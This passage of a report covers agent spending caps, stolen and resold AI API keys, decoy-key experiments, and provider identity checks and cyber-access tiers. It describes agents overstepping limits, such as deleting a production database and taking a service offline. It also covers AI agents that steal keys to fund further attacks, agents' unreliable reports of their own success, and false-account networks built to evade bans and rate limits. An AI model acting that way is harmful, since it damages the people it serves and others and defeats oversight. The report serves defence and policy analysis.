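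The labels are a weak point because, as Cloudflare (2026) acknowledges, the gateway does not verify them. If each label has its own budget, an agent that can change its label can get a new budget. Cloudflare's remedy, which it was testing with selected customers in June, is to take the identity from a login or a service token. A separate budget for the whole gateway also limits the loss, since it counts every request regardless of label.

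When budgets are nested, a call must fit within the agent's, the team's and the organisation's. Zuplo (2026) sells a gateway with budgets at the app, team and gateway levels. It enforces the team and gateway budgets outside the configuration that an app's owner controls, so the owner can't disable them by accident or on purpose. When it blocks a request, the error message shows which level's budget blocked it.

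A team's budget does not have to equal the sum of its agents' caps. The ten agents in the earlier example had caps totalling $195 and normally cost $147 a month. A team budget of $160 would reduce the loss if several of them failed together. But if the coding agent spent its full $150, only $10 would remain for the nine email agents, which normally need $27. With a team budget of $195 or more, no agent can use up another's share.

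### Runaway loops

An agent can spend heavily even when no one is attacking it, for example if it keeps retrying a command that cannot succeed. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes agents that repeatedly restart a service to repair it, or delegate so many subtasks that they use up the budget.

Such loops get more expensive as they run, because the agent resends a growing conversation at each step. With the growth assumed earlier, an agent sends 9.9 million input tokens in 100 steps and 37.8 million in 200. At $4 per million without caching, those tokens cost about $40 and $151. Stopping the agent at step 100 instead of step 200 saves nearly three quarters of the cost.

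A monthly cap may take effect far too late, since a loop can spend the whole month's money in one night. A daily budget of $10 limits the loss to $10 a day, but a loop that is still running can resume when the budget resets. Podala Narasimha recommends combining budgets with limits on the rate of actions and with circuit breakers, which are rules that halt an agent after repeated failures, such as the same command failing five times. The paper reports no measurements of how well this works. However, a circuit breaker can stop an agent after it has spent only a few cents, because it responds to repeated failures rather than to the amount spent.

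### When a cap stops a live service

The main objection to hard caps is that they can halt a service that customers depend on. OpenAI's documentation includes this warning. A cap can also stop a service by mistake. In *Tier 2 upgrade not propagating to API backend* (2026), a Gemini customer reported that Google had raised the account's limit to $2,000 but kept refusing requests for more than eight days, although the account had used only about $250 that month. Another customer reported in *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026) that Google was blocking a project that had used less than half its cap.

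Outsiders can also exhaust a budget. *I spent $200 a month to SEO-poison Google search results* (Yue, 2026) describes a demonstration website on which Gemini generated a new page, with new links, for every visit. Google's search crawler kept following the links, and Yue noticed only when a credit card statement showed a charge of $600. The bill had averaged about $20 a day in July. At that rate, a spending cap with a ten-minute delay would have allowed about 14 cents of overspending, but it would also have taken the site offline.

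The crawler was not a deliberate attack, but someone could shut down a competitor's chatbot by sending it requests until it reached its spending cap. Without a cap, the competitor would have to pay for those requests. Separate budgets or rate limits for each visitor partly solve both problems, because one visitor can no longer use up the whole budget. All of Yue's crawler traffic came from a single network address, so a limit for each address would have been enough. An attacker with many addresses or accounts is harder to stop this way.

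Cloudflare's gateway can also switch to a cheaper model when the budget for the preferred one runs out. Falling back from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Haiku 5.5 makes each call forty times cheaper, but the agent keeps spending, so the cheaper model needs its own cap. The agent also keeps its tools, which a weaker model may use less reliably.

Interrupting an agent that runs tests overnight does little harm, so a hard cap close to the expected spending is the better choice. For a live service, a hard cap well above normal use is better, with alerts set below it so that somebody has time to act before the service stops.

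### Cheap calls that do serious damage

Even a perfectly enforced cap limits only spending, which is a poor measure of the harm an agent does. A cap does restrict harm that takes many calls. An email agent with $5 to spend on Haiku can make about 833 of the calls priced earlier, enough to annoy several hundred people but not a million. But the agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only one request to Railway, which used no model tokens. A model call that leads to such a request might cost $0.24, and a budget small enough to prevent that call would be too small to be useful.

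Podala Narasimha gives a similar example from Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. An agent with permission to change the number of copies of a program can set that number to zero and take a production service offline. The paper's remedy is a rule in Kubernetes that refuses any request from an agent to delete a program or reduce it to zero copies, however little the agent has spent.

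## How leaked and stolen keys are used

A key's permissions and spending cap apply to anyone who holds it, including a thief. LLMjacking is the use of stolen keys or cloud credentials to run language models at the victim's expense. Researchers at Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the term in May 2024, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). In the case they described, an intruder exploited a flaw in a victim's web software, found Amazon cloud credentials and used them to reach Claude models. Sysdig estimated the cost could reach $46,000 a day, according to TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers*.

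### From exposure to discovery

Most keys leak in ordinary ways, such as when developers publish them by mistake with their code or leave them in files that a web server sends to anyone who requests them. Some password-stealing malware now also reads the settings files of AI coding tools, which often hold paid API keys in plain text, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, an article on a Google report of September 2026. Intruders also break into services that store keys for many customers.

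Someone who finds a key usually tests it first. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes a group that collected keys from public code and sent requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. At the Claude Opus 5.5 prices given earlier, a test with 100 input tokens and 10 output tokens costs $0.0006.

If the key works, the thief can run models with it or sell access. Some buyers get an account's login details. Others send their requests to a gateway, which forwards them to the provider using stolen keys and tracks how much each buyer uses. This works much like a company's own gateway, except that buyers pay whoever runs the gateway, while the provider bills the victims for the usage.

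The misuse ends when someone revokes the key, usually after an alert, a notice from the provider or an unexpectedly large bill. This can take a while. A thief used a key belonging to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*.

### What a theft does to each control

A stolen key passes the provider's validity and permission checks, so the provider runs the model and charges the victim. The victim's limits still apply. For example, a key that permits only Claude Haiku 5.5 and has a $5 cap gives a thief about $5 worth of Haiku. However, the provider counts the thief's requests together with the victim's, so a thief who uses up the cap or the rate limit also stops the victim's agents.

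The usage log records the thief's requests under the victim's key and account. A provider that investigates a harmful request will find the victim first, and may need network addresses or other evidence to work out that someone else sent it. Resale makes this harder because one victim's log may contain requests from many buyers, and a buyer's requests may be spread across several victims' accounts.

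A stolen cloud credential can do more damage than a model provider's API key, because it may also let the thief change the controls. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* describes a case from May 2026 that the security company CrowdStrike investigated. The thief had a long-term access key for a cloud account that at first could not use the AI models. The thief obtained temporary credentials, raised those credentials' permissions and completed the steps that the cloud service required for model access. Nearly 200,000 requests followed in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second, before rate limits slowed them. The requests varied so much in size and model that many appeared to come from a reseller's customers.

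CrowdStrike also describes attackers who run models only to inflate the victim's bill, a practice it calls cost harvesting. These attackers have no use for the models' answers, so limiting which models a key can call helps against them only to the extent that it keeps the bill down.

### Experiments with decoy keys

Researchers can measure how quickly thieves act by leaving keys for them to steal. In 2024 the security company Permiso set up an account on Amazon Bedrock, turned on logging of prompts and responses, and put the account's access key in a public file on GitHub, a site where developers share code. According to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*, Permiso published the key on 25 June and AWS notified it the same day. Strangers were trying the key within minutes, but heavy use began only about 40 days later, when they sent more than 75,000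 prompts in two days. Most were sexual roleplay, apparently from customers of a chatbot service, and a small percentage involved child sexual abuse. If the account had belonged to an ordinary company, the logs would have shown this activity under the company's name.

AWS restricted the key on 1 August, 37 days after sending the notice. Going by these dates, the heavy use started a few days after the restriction, so the restriction probably did not block Bedrock at that point. AWS replied that its services had worked as designed and that Permiso had deliberately ignored good security practice. This describes the experiment fairly, but customers who leak keys by accident have often ignored good practice too.

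In a smaller study from September 2026, *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, a security researcher who writes as hrbrmstr (2026) ran decoy servers with files that appeared to contain AWS credentials. The credentials triggered an alert when anyone used them, and AWS refused nearly everything their holder tried. Over six days, six machines rented from Google Cloud took 53 sets of credentials (52 by another count in the same post). On 29 August a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets and made 19 calls to Amazon's cheapest text model, the first ten seconds after the server had issued the credential. On 3 September a machine in Brussels also tried a model call after ten seconds. A separate operator used stolen decoys to check how many emails and text messages the account could send, so thieves look for more than model access.

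Every model call failed, so the study cannot show what the thief would have done next. hrbrmstr suggests the thief might have resold the credential, used it directly, or checked what else it could reach. hrbrmstr could not tell whether one person or several controlled the six machines.

AWS reported a similar result from its own decoys in December. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) describes a decoy that imitated a server offering tools to AI agents. An intruder found the tool that gave out fake cloud credentials in 348 milliseconds and tested the credentials within ten seconds. It then took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, including a request for a Bedrock key. AWS judged with moderate confidence that the intruder was an AI agent.

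| Experiment | First attempt to use the key | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Permiso, 2024 | Within minutes of publication | More than 75,000 prompts in two days, about 40 days later |
| hrbrmstr, 2026 | Ten seconds after issue | AWS refused every model call |
| AWS, 2026 | Within ten seconds of discovery | 94 actions in 12.7 minutes |

In all three experiments, a warning sent the same day would have arrived after the first use. The table does not prove that thieves sped up from minutes to seconds between 2024 and 2026, because the experiments started timing at different points. Permiso started when it published the key, so its figure includes the time strangers needed to find it. In the two later experiments, the thief already had the credential when timing began.

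### Google keys that gained new powers

The keys in all these experiments were secret from the start. Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that some Google keys became secrets only after their owners had published them. Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes a program for finding leaked keys and so benefits from concern about them.

For years, Google told developers to put their keys for services such as Google Maps into web pages, where any visitor can read them. The keys identified a project for billing and gave no access to private data. But Google used the same kind of key for Gemini. If someone switched on the Gemini API in a project, the project's existing unrestricted keys also worked for Gemini, and Google sent no warning. Anyone who copied such a key from a web page could run Gemini at the owner's expense and read files the owner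 had uploaded to it.

Truffle Security searched a public archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 working keys with this access. Their owners included banks, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The archive covers only part of the web, so the real number was probably higher.

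When Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025, Google first replied that the behaviour was intended. It reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December, after seeing examples from its own websites, and soon began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini. Google also planned to limit new AI Studio keys to Gemini by default, block any keys it found had leaked, and notify their owners. It was still working on the underlying cause in February 2026.

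The customers had followed Google's instructions, and a review of their keys when they published them would have found nothing wrong. A new service can expand what an old key permits, much as a new model becomes available to every project that uses a denylist. Customers therefore have to check existing keys whenever they enable a service, or restrict each key to named services from the start.

### A market for stolen access

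On 2 November 2026, Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident response business, published *The Rise of LLMJacking*. Mandiant had responded to several such thefts that year, at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. Fraudulent charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before anyone cut off access, according to the passages quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. Companies tend to call in Mandiant after serious intrusions, so these losses are probably larger than usual. Menow's *Des accès à l’IA volés puis revendus* also warns against treating the figures as an average.

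In one case, a thief made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. The thief made about 17 calls a second at a little under $2 each, which is roughly eight times the price of the Opus 5.5 call in the earlier example. The victim was losing around $120,000 an hour, so a spending cap with a ten-minute delay would still have let through about $20,000 beyond the budget. The same delay would have let through $286 in the Gemini theft of February 2026.

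The thief was supplying Jet Night, a service that sells an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month. Google says a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and believes Jet Night can profit only by using stolen keys. At the average price per call in this case, $60 would pay for only about 30 calls, though a low price alone doesn't prove theft. Jet Night also told its customers about several outages, which probably occurred because victims had found the intrusions and revoked their keys.

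Google calls such services LLM mixers. The people who run them are often not the ones who break into companies, and one investigation found two such groups working together. Earlier in the year, Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* described a marketplace that sold access at 40 to 60 per cent below the official price. According to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article, Google later found discounts of up to 97 per cent, and some sellers promised a free replacement if the provider blocked an account. These sellers may therefore keep a customer even after the account is blocked.

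The market seems to be growing. A Google adviser told journalists that the company had seen only a handful of these incidents at the start of 2026, Infor.pl reports. The average price of an AI account on criminal forums more than doubled during the year. ITmedia reports that the numbers of buyers and sellers both rose sharply, so the higher price suggests that demand outpaced supply. These figures come from forums that Google monitors, and nobody knows how much trade happens elsewhere.

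### Services that intruders switch on

Companies that don't use AI models can also get these bills. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim's AI services were off and the intruder turned them on with stolen credentials. CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate* reports that Sysdig had seen this in 2024, when it recorded more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock on one day in July.

One group that Google tracks tried to create more keys and enable more services in victims' projects, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that another intruder repeatedly created and deleted service accounts to get around rate limits, and checked the victim's billing page to see the financial effect. A limit on the whole account would still have applied, whichever service account the intruder used.

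Intruders can also take over the computers an agent needs. ITmedia describes one who used a developer's exposed GitHub token to enter a company's Google Cloud account, switched on Gemini Enterprise and built an AI system there. The intruder applied for a larger allowance of graphics processors, started several large machines at the company's expense, and ran the system on the company's data. A cap on model calls alone would not have limited the cost of those machines.

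### The OpenCode breach

A developer who uses several model providers may store all the keys in one tool. On 16 October 2026 attackers broke into OpenCode Console, which manages such keys for users of the OpenCode coding agent. Users then reported unauthorised charges ranging from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag (2026), citing TechCrunch. OpenCode told affected users the next day to revoke and replace their keys, and contacted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. As of 20 October it had not explained how the attackers got in.

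OpenCode called the incident a large-scale distillation attack, in which attackers collect models' answers to train another model. If that is correct, the victims paid to produce someone else's training data, and a refund from OpenCode would not make up for the providers' loss. The public evidence does not establish whether distillation was the attackers' main purpose.

Attackers also took API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other services from Zeabur, a Taiwanese cloud platform, and ran up charges on them, according to the OECD's *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026). In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) say that their employer, the security company Wiz, linked nine incidents at AI developer platforms in October to attacks by AI agents. A company's own gateway can expose keys too. Intruders have exploited a flaw in LiteLLM,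 a widely used gateway, that exposes the keys for every provider behind it, according to tl;dr sec's summary of findings by the internet-scanning company Censys.

Short-lived credentials reduce this risk because the gateway stores fewer lasting secrets. If the gateway must store static keys, the customer also needs a cap at each provider, because a thief who steals those keys can call the providers directly and bypass the gateway's own caps.

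### Agents that paid for their own searches

In October 2026 other attackers were also using AI agents to look for API keys, and they used some of the keys they stole to pay for the model calls behind further searches, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. Amazon described the campaign on 13 November. The agents ran on Artex, an open-source security-testing program in which a planning agent divides a job among other agents. They looked for AI applications exposed to the internet, extracted API keys, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool.

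Amazon learned this because the agents sent some of their requests to its decoys, which imitated services for reaching language models. An agent sends its context with each model call, so the requests contained the agents' instructions and notes on earlier work. Amazon captured such requests between 3 October and 5 November.

The records show that human operators set the goals, although the agents paid for some of their own model use. The operators told the agents to work through countries in a fixed order, to prefer companies' live systems to personal projects, and to grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could reach. They also excluded government domains and targets in mainland China.

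The extent of the damage is less certain. According to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*, Amazon stressed that the agents may not have breached all of the hundreds of targets named in the records, and it could not verify every outcome the agents recorded. An agent's note that it succeeded is weak evidence that it did, for much the same reason that the PocketOS agent's explanation of its mistake is weak evidence of the cause.

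Amazon attributed the campaigns with moderate confidence to several separate groups linked to China. It cited instructions in simplified Chinese, time zone settings, the choice of targets, and tools that such groups often use. The developer of Artex is also Chinese, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, so the use of Artex would by itself be weak evidence of who was behind an attack.

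A campaign like this can pay for itself as long as

v > c

where v is the model use that the average stolen key provides before it stops working, and c is the cost of the model calls needed to find one. Suppose an agent needs 500 calls of the size priced earlier to find each key. On Claude Opus 5.5 without caching, c is $120, and keys with $5 left under their caps would not cover it. On Claude Haiku 5.5, c is only $3, and they would.

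Low caps and quick revocation make key theft less profitable but may not end it. The FBI found that attackers using Artex mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, partly because they are cheap. A pool of keys also lets the agents continue with another customer's key when one victim revokes theirs.

### What the defences can do

Secret scanning is an automated search for text that looks like a key. A company can scan its own code before publishing it, and providers scan public sites for keys they have issued. AWS found Permiso's key this way on the first day. But a provider cannot scan a criminal's private collection, and it may know about a leak without knowing the cause. In April 2026 OpenAI reportedly warned a customer of Vercel, a web hosting company, about a leaked key nine days before Vercel disclosed a breach, though Trend Micro notes that the only source is that customer's post. Even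 after a provider sends a warning, the owner has to read it and act on it, while thieves test keys within seconds.

Automatic quarantine removes that wait because the provider itself restricts the leaked key. The provider has to act quickly and restrict the right services, and AWS apparently did neither in Permiso's case. A provider that quarantines a key by mistake may also interrupt a customer's live service. The risk of theft is so high for a key found on a public website that immediate blocking seems justified, if the customer can get a replacement quickly.

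Customers can also disable services they don't use. This stops a thief with an ordinary key from using them, but an intruder who can change the account's settings can turn them back on. Disabling services is more effective if only a separate administrator, whose credentials no program holds, can enable them. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation as a critical security event, since large charges can follow within hours.

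Rotation is the regular replacement of keys. If a company replaces its keys every midnight and revokes the old ones, a key stolen at a random time works for another 12 hours on average. At the rate of the February Gemini theft, $1,715 an hour, that would cost about $20,600. A stolen credential that lasts one hour would work for another half hour on average and cost about $860. In both cases, the thief may steal the new credential too if the original leak is still open. Menow adds that putting a new key into a program's settings does not disable the old one, which works until someone revokes it at the provider.

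hrbrmstr also recommends planting decoy keys next to real ones. A thief cannot tell them apart, and one who tests everything within seconds will set off an alert almost at once. The decoy warns of thefts only from the place where it sits, though, and somebody still has to revoke the real keys. Ideally the alert would trigger this automatically.

### Who should pay for stolen usage

*AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (Wiggers) describes a three-person agency that received a $14,000 AWS bill for one day after attackers stole its access keys and ran Claude on Bedrock. Such customers can argue that they neither made nor wanted the calls, and that the provider was in a better position to notice them. The provider sees the requests as they arrive, while the customer may not see the charges until about a day later. The provider also decides how quickly a cap takes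 effect and what a new key permits by default. If it can charge in full for fraudulent use, it has less reason to speed up detection, charge reporting and caps, or to improve the default permissions.

Providers reply that they did not lose the keys. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reports that, after another series of thefts, AWS said its services "were not compromised and operated as designed" and that attackers had used credentials from customers' compromised applications. Customers decide where to store their keys and what permissions the keys have. The provider has also used computing time on calls made with stolen keys, and it usually cannot distinguish theft from a busy day of legitimate use. If it refunded every claim, customers would have less reason to protect their keys, and some would dispute bills that their own agents had run up.

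Both arguments are strong, but they apply to different stages of a theft. A customer who publishes an unrestricted key and ignores a warning could have prevented most of the loss with little effort, and should pay for it. A provider that knows a key is public but keeps accepting requests with it for five weeks should pay for the losses in that period, at least if it could have blocked the key. Google's case for charging customers is especially weak where it had told them to publish their keys and then gave those keys access to Gemini. When a tool loses its users' keys, the tool's owner is the obvious party to pay. Zeabur's founder promised compensation, though a small company may not be able to cover a loss that grows by $120,000 an hour.

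Whether a provider refunds charges from a stolen key seems to depend on the case and on publicity. Google reimbursed two customers after a news article about them appeared, but reportedly offered no reduction on the $82,314 Gemini bill. A fixed limit on the customer's liability would be more predictable. If customers paid for stolen usage up to their chosen cap and providers paid for the rest, customers would have a reason to set low caps and providers to enforce them quickly. Providers could still refuse to cover customers who had ignored a warning.

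Refunding the owner of a stolen key does not help the people attacked with it, and the attacker can keep using the key if the provider leaves it working. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, argues in World Journal's *Google威脅情報小組警示：LLM劫持正興起* that cutting off stolen access also protects others from large numbers of cheap, autonomous attacks.

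## What providers can control through accounts

An API key proves only that the sender of a request had a copy of the key. The account behind the key adds a claim about who the customer is, a way to pay, a usage history, and a contract that lets the provider refuse service. The account still doesn't prove who is running an agent, but the provider can check these details before accepting a customer and can withdraw service later.

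A customer's claimed identity may be only an email address until the provider asks for documents. Payment details are harder to invent, and the same card on several accounts suggests that one person controls them. A customer's history also affects how fast its agents can work. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed what four large providers had documented by May 2026. At OpenAI, customers qualified for higher usage tiers as their total payments reached $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000. Anthropic allowed 50 requests a minute in its lowest tier and 4,000 in its fourth, so a new customer who wanted to misuse Claude on a large scale had to work slowly or open many accounts. The contract can also let a provider drop a customer who has paid every bill and broken no law.

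### From sign-up to appeal

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks every customer for identity documents. OpenAI's checks on organisations date from April 2025, when it announced that some future models might be open only to verified organisations (Singh, 2025, *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*). Under the rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* as of August 2026, the company may check the business, the person or both. A business gives its legal name, address and, if asked, a registration or tax number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. A person shows a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a selfie.

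Each person can verify only one account or organisation. This rule probably hinders false accounts more than the others do, because anyone who wants a hundred verified accounts needs a hundred people's documents, real or forged.

Anthropic asks for much the same evidence, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. It may ask when a customer tries to use certain capabilities or during a routine check. A contractor, Persona, holds the ID images and selfies, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for example when it reviews an appeal.

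A customer who passes the check may still need separate approval for a model or programme, and an administrator may then have to switch it on for particular users or projects. The provider continues to monitor use after approval. Anthropic has a Safeguards team that looks for misuse and enforces its policies in real time. Ansari describes the team's responses as a sequence of throttling, suspension and termination. Throttling slows an agent down, while suspension stops all the agents in the account or workspace, including any not involved in the misuse.

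Customers who think Anthropic has banned them wrongly can send an appeal form to the same Safeguards team. OpenAI's staff can't override a failed verification or give more details about the decision, and whether the customer can retry or appeal depends on the product. But a customer who fails verification keeps any access it already had, so failing is much less serious than being banned.

### Models that help some accounts and refuse others

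The functions a user can access may depend on their account. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers when it released the model in September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity, which means it may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

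OpenAI manages this kind of access through Daybreak, a programme for people who defend computer systems. Approved customers get fewer refusals on security work. Daybreak Blue is for tasks such as malware analysis and is open to individuals, while Daybreak Red covers more dangerous research and accepts only organisations, with rare exceptions. By late November, OpenAI applied these rules:

| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
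|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

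After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for a user or an API project. For the newer models, the request must also specify Daybreak. Two agents in the same company can therefore send Astra the same question and get different treatment if only one works in a project with Daybreak enabled.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often OpenAI's models carried out advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of the requests on an ordinary account and 2.0 per cent with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only through Red, completed 95.0 per cent. In this test, the account's approval made little difference to how Sol behaved, but it determined whether the customer could use GPT-5.6-Cyber.

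These are OpenAI's own figures, and they measure whether the models comply with requests more than how skilled they are. On a separate test of building an exploit, Sol with Blue access beat the Cyber model under the standard conditions. OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risk from misuse or misalignment. An identity check addresses only some of that risk, because an approved customer's agent is still vulnerable to prompt injection.

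Anthropic's equivalent has three levels of access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Malware analysis, incident response | Authorised attacks to test a system | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
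| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Applicants for higher levels of access must provide more evidence. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two testers with recognised certificates. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Anthropic prohibits some activities at every level, including extortion and mass destruction of data, and can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

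The programme also restricts how customers connect. In Anthropic's console, the two higher levels work only in workspaces with API keys turned off, so customers have to use short-lived credentials instead. Defense Access allows keys that expire within seven days, but only until 15 December 2026. Without these restrictions, a thief who copied a key could use the approved customer's capabilities as well as its credit.

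### What documented controls can be expected to stop

Ansari's survey covers twenty ways to govern a model while it is in use, from token counting to cryptographic proofs. Fifteen of them, including customer identification, access levels and suspension, already exist in commercial products. According to Ansari, providers identify customers through authenticated accounts and traceable requests, but this is "not full regulatory KYC" (know-your-customer checks like those banks must carry out).

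An available control can still fail against a determined opponent. Ansari rates thirteen of the twenty controls as adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources, and three against a state-level user. None is adequate against a state that runs models on its own machines.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, based mainly on providers' documentation and earlier research. A second person rated seven of the controls and agreed on five. Nobody tried to defeat the controls, so the survey is better evidence of what providers offer than of how well the controls work. Its general pattern is still plausible, and Anthropic's experience with false accounts illustrates it.

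### Networks of false accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude to train their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the three could not sign up under their own names. Fortune (2026) treated the claims as allegations. Anthropic said other companies had corroborated some of its findings, but it published no account records that outsiders could check. It also used the report to argue for export controls on chips.

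On average, each account made roughly 670 exchanges. If an exchange is about one model call, that is about as many as in eight average coding sessions in Zhu and colleagues' data, so a typical account may not have looked unusual. But usage varied widely. Moonshot made 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says gave it away |
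|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing across accounts; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, signs of common infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

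Anthropic reports shared payment methods only for DeepSeek, which accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. Payment details are less useful when a reseller opens the accounts, because they lead to the reseller rather than its customers.

The content of the requests looked suspicious only when they were viewed together. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any business might send. Tens of thousands of variations on that prompt, sent from hundreds of accounts and all aimed at the same narrow skill, are hard to explain as ordinary business. A provider has to compare accounts to see this pattern.

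The companies got their access from proxy services that resell Claude through large networks of false accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. These networks also get around rate limits. Eighty accounts in Anthropic's lowest tier can together send as many requests a minute as one account in the fourth tier, and 20,000 could in principle send a million.

When Anthropic bans one account, the network replaces it. The daily cost of doing so is

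N × f / L

where N is the number of accounts, f is the cost of opening a new one, and L is the average number of days before a ban. Suppose a network has 20,000 accounts that last ten days each. It has to open 2,000 a day, which costs $2,000 if each costs $1, or $100,000 if the operator has to pay $50 for a convincing identity. The prices are invented, but the formula shows why verification and detection work well together. Verification raises f and faster detection reduces L.

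Anthropic has since tightened verification for education, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most. It has also built tools that detect coordination between accounts, and it shares signs of such campaigns with other AI companies and cloud providers. Providers need to respond quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

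Google Threat Intelligence Group described similar attempts that month in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The main example is a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. That is smaller than even DeepSeek's share of the Claude campaigns. Google blames companies and researchers around the world but names none of them. It counts prompts rather than accounts, so readers cannot tell from the report whether the attempts relied much on false accounts.

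Google says it recognised the campaign as it happened and protected Gemini's reasoning. Limiting what the answers reveal works even when the provider doesn't know who the customer is, or when a verified customer is copying the model. It helps less when the ordinary answers are the training data, as with much of the coding work that MiniMax allegedly collected.

### Resellers and their users

Legitimate intermediaries also hide individual users from the provider, much as a company's gateway hides its agents. When a coding-tool company buys model access for its users, it sends all their requests through its own account. Unlike the sellers of stolen access described earlier, these companies pay for what they use, and the provider knows who they are.

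The arrangement can also inconvenience honest users. In *Cyber blocks*, a forum thread, a Cursor user complains that Anthropic's safeguards kept blocking requests. Anthropic's application form sent the user back to Cursor, where staff replied that verification was still in preparation and would go to enterprise teams first. Under Anthropic's current rules, users of participating platforms can apply to Anthropic directly. The platform gives the user an enrolment link, and Anthropic links the approval to the user's account on the platform.

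Both companies are stricter about their cyber programmes. OpenAI bars customers from reselling Daybreak access or sharing it with outsiders. Anthropic lets approved security firms serve clients only after a further review of each service. In one permitted arrangement, the firm's own staff operate Claude and check the results, and the client never prompts the model. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt Claude freely. These rules keep an identified company responsible for every request, although Anthropic and OpenAI still rely on that company to follow them.

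An intermediary can also add its own checks. Ansari notes that Google's cloud platform runs a separate filter for images of child sexual abuse on the Claude models it hosts. The platform also logs prompts and responses for 60 days for some powerful models, whatever the model's developer does.

For ordinary services, a reseller could attach a stable code to each user's requests without sharing the user's name. The provider could then block one user without blocking the whole reseller, and ask for the name only in serious cases. This would work only if the reseller were honest, because the operator of a false-account network could invent the codes.

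### Know-your-customer checks and the law

Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's cyber programme with bank checks on customers. Banks verify who a customer is, establish what normal activity looks like for that customer, and examine risky customers more closely. Anthropic's programme has clear counterparts to the first and third checks. The second fits less well, because Anthropic's cyber safeguards mainly block certain kinds of request rather than compare a customer's activity with its past behaviour.

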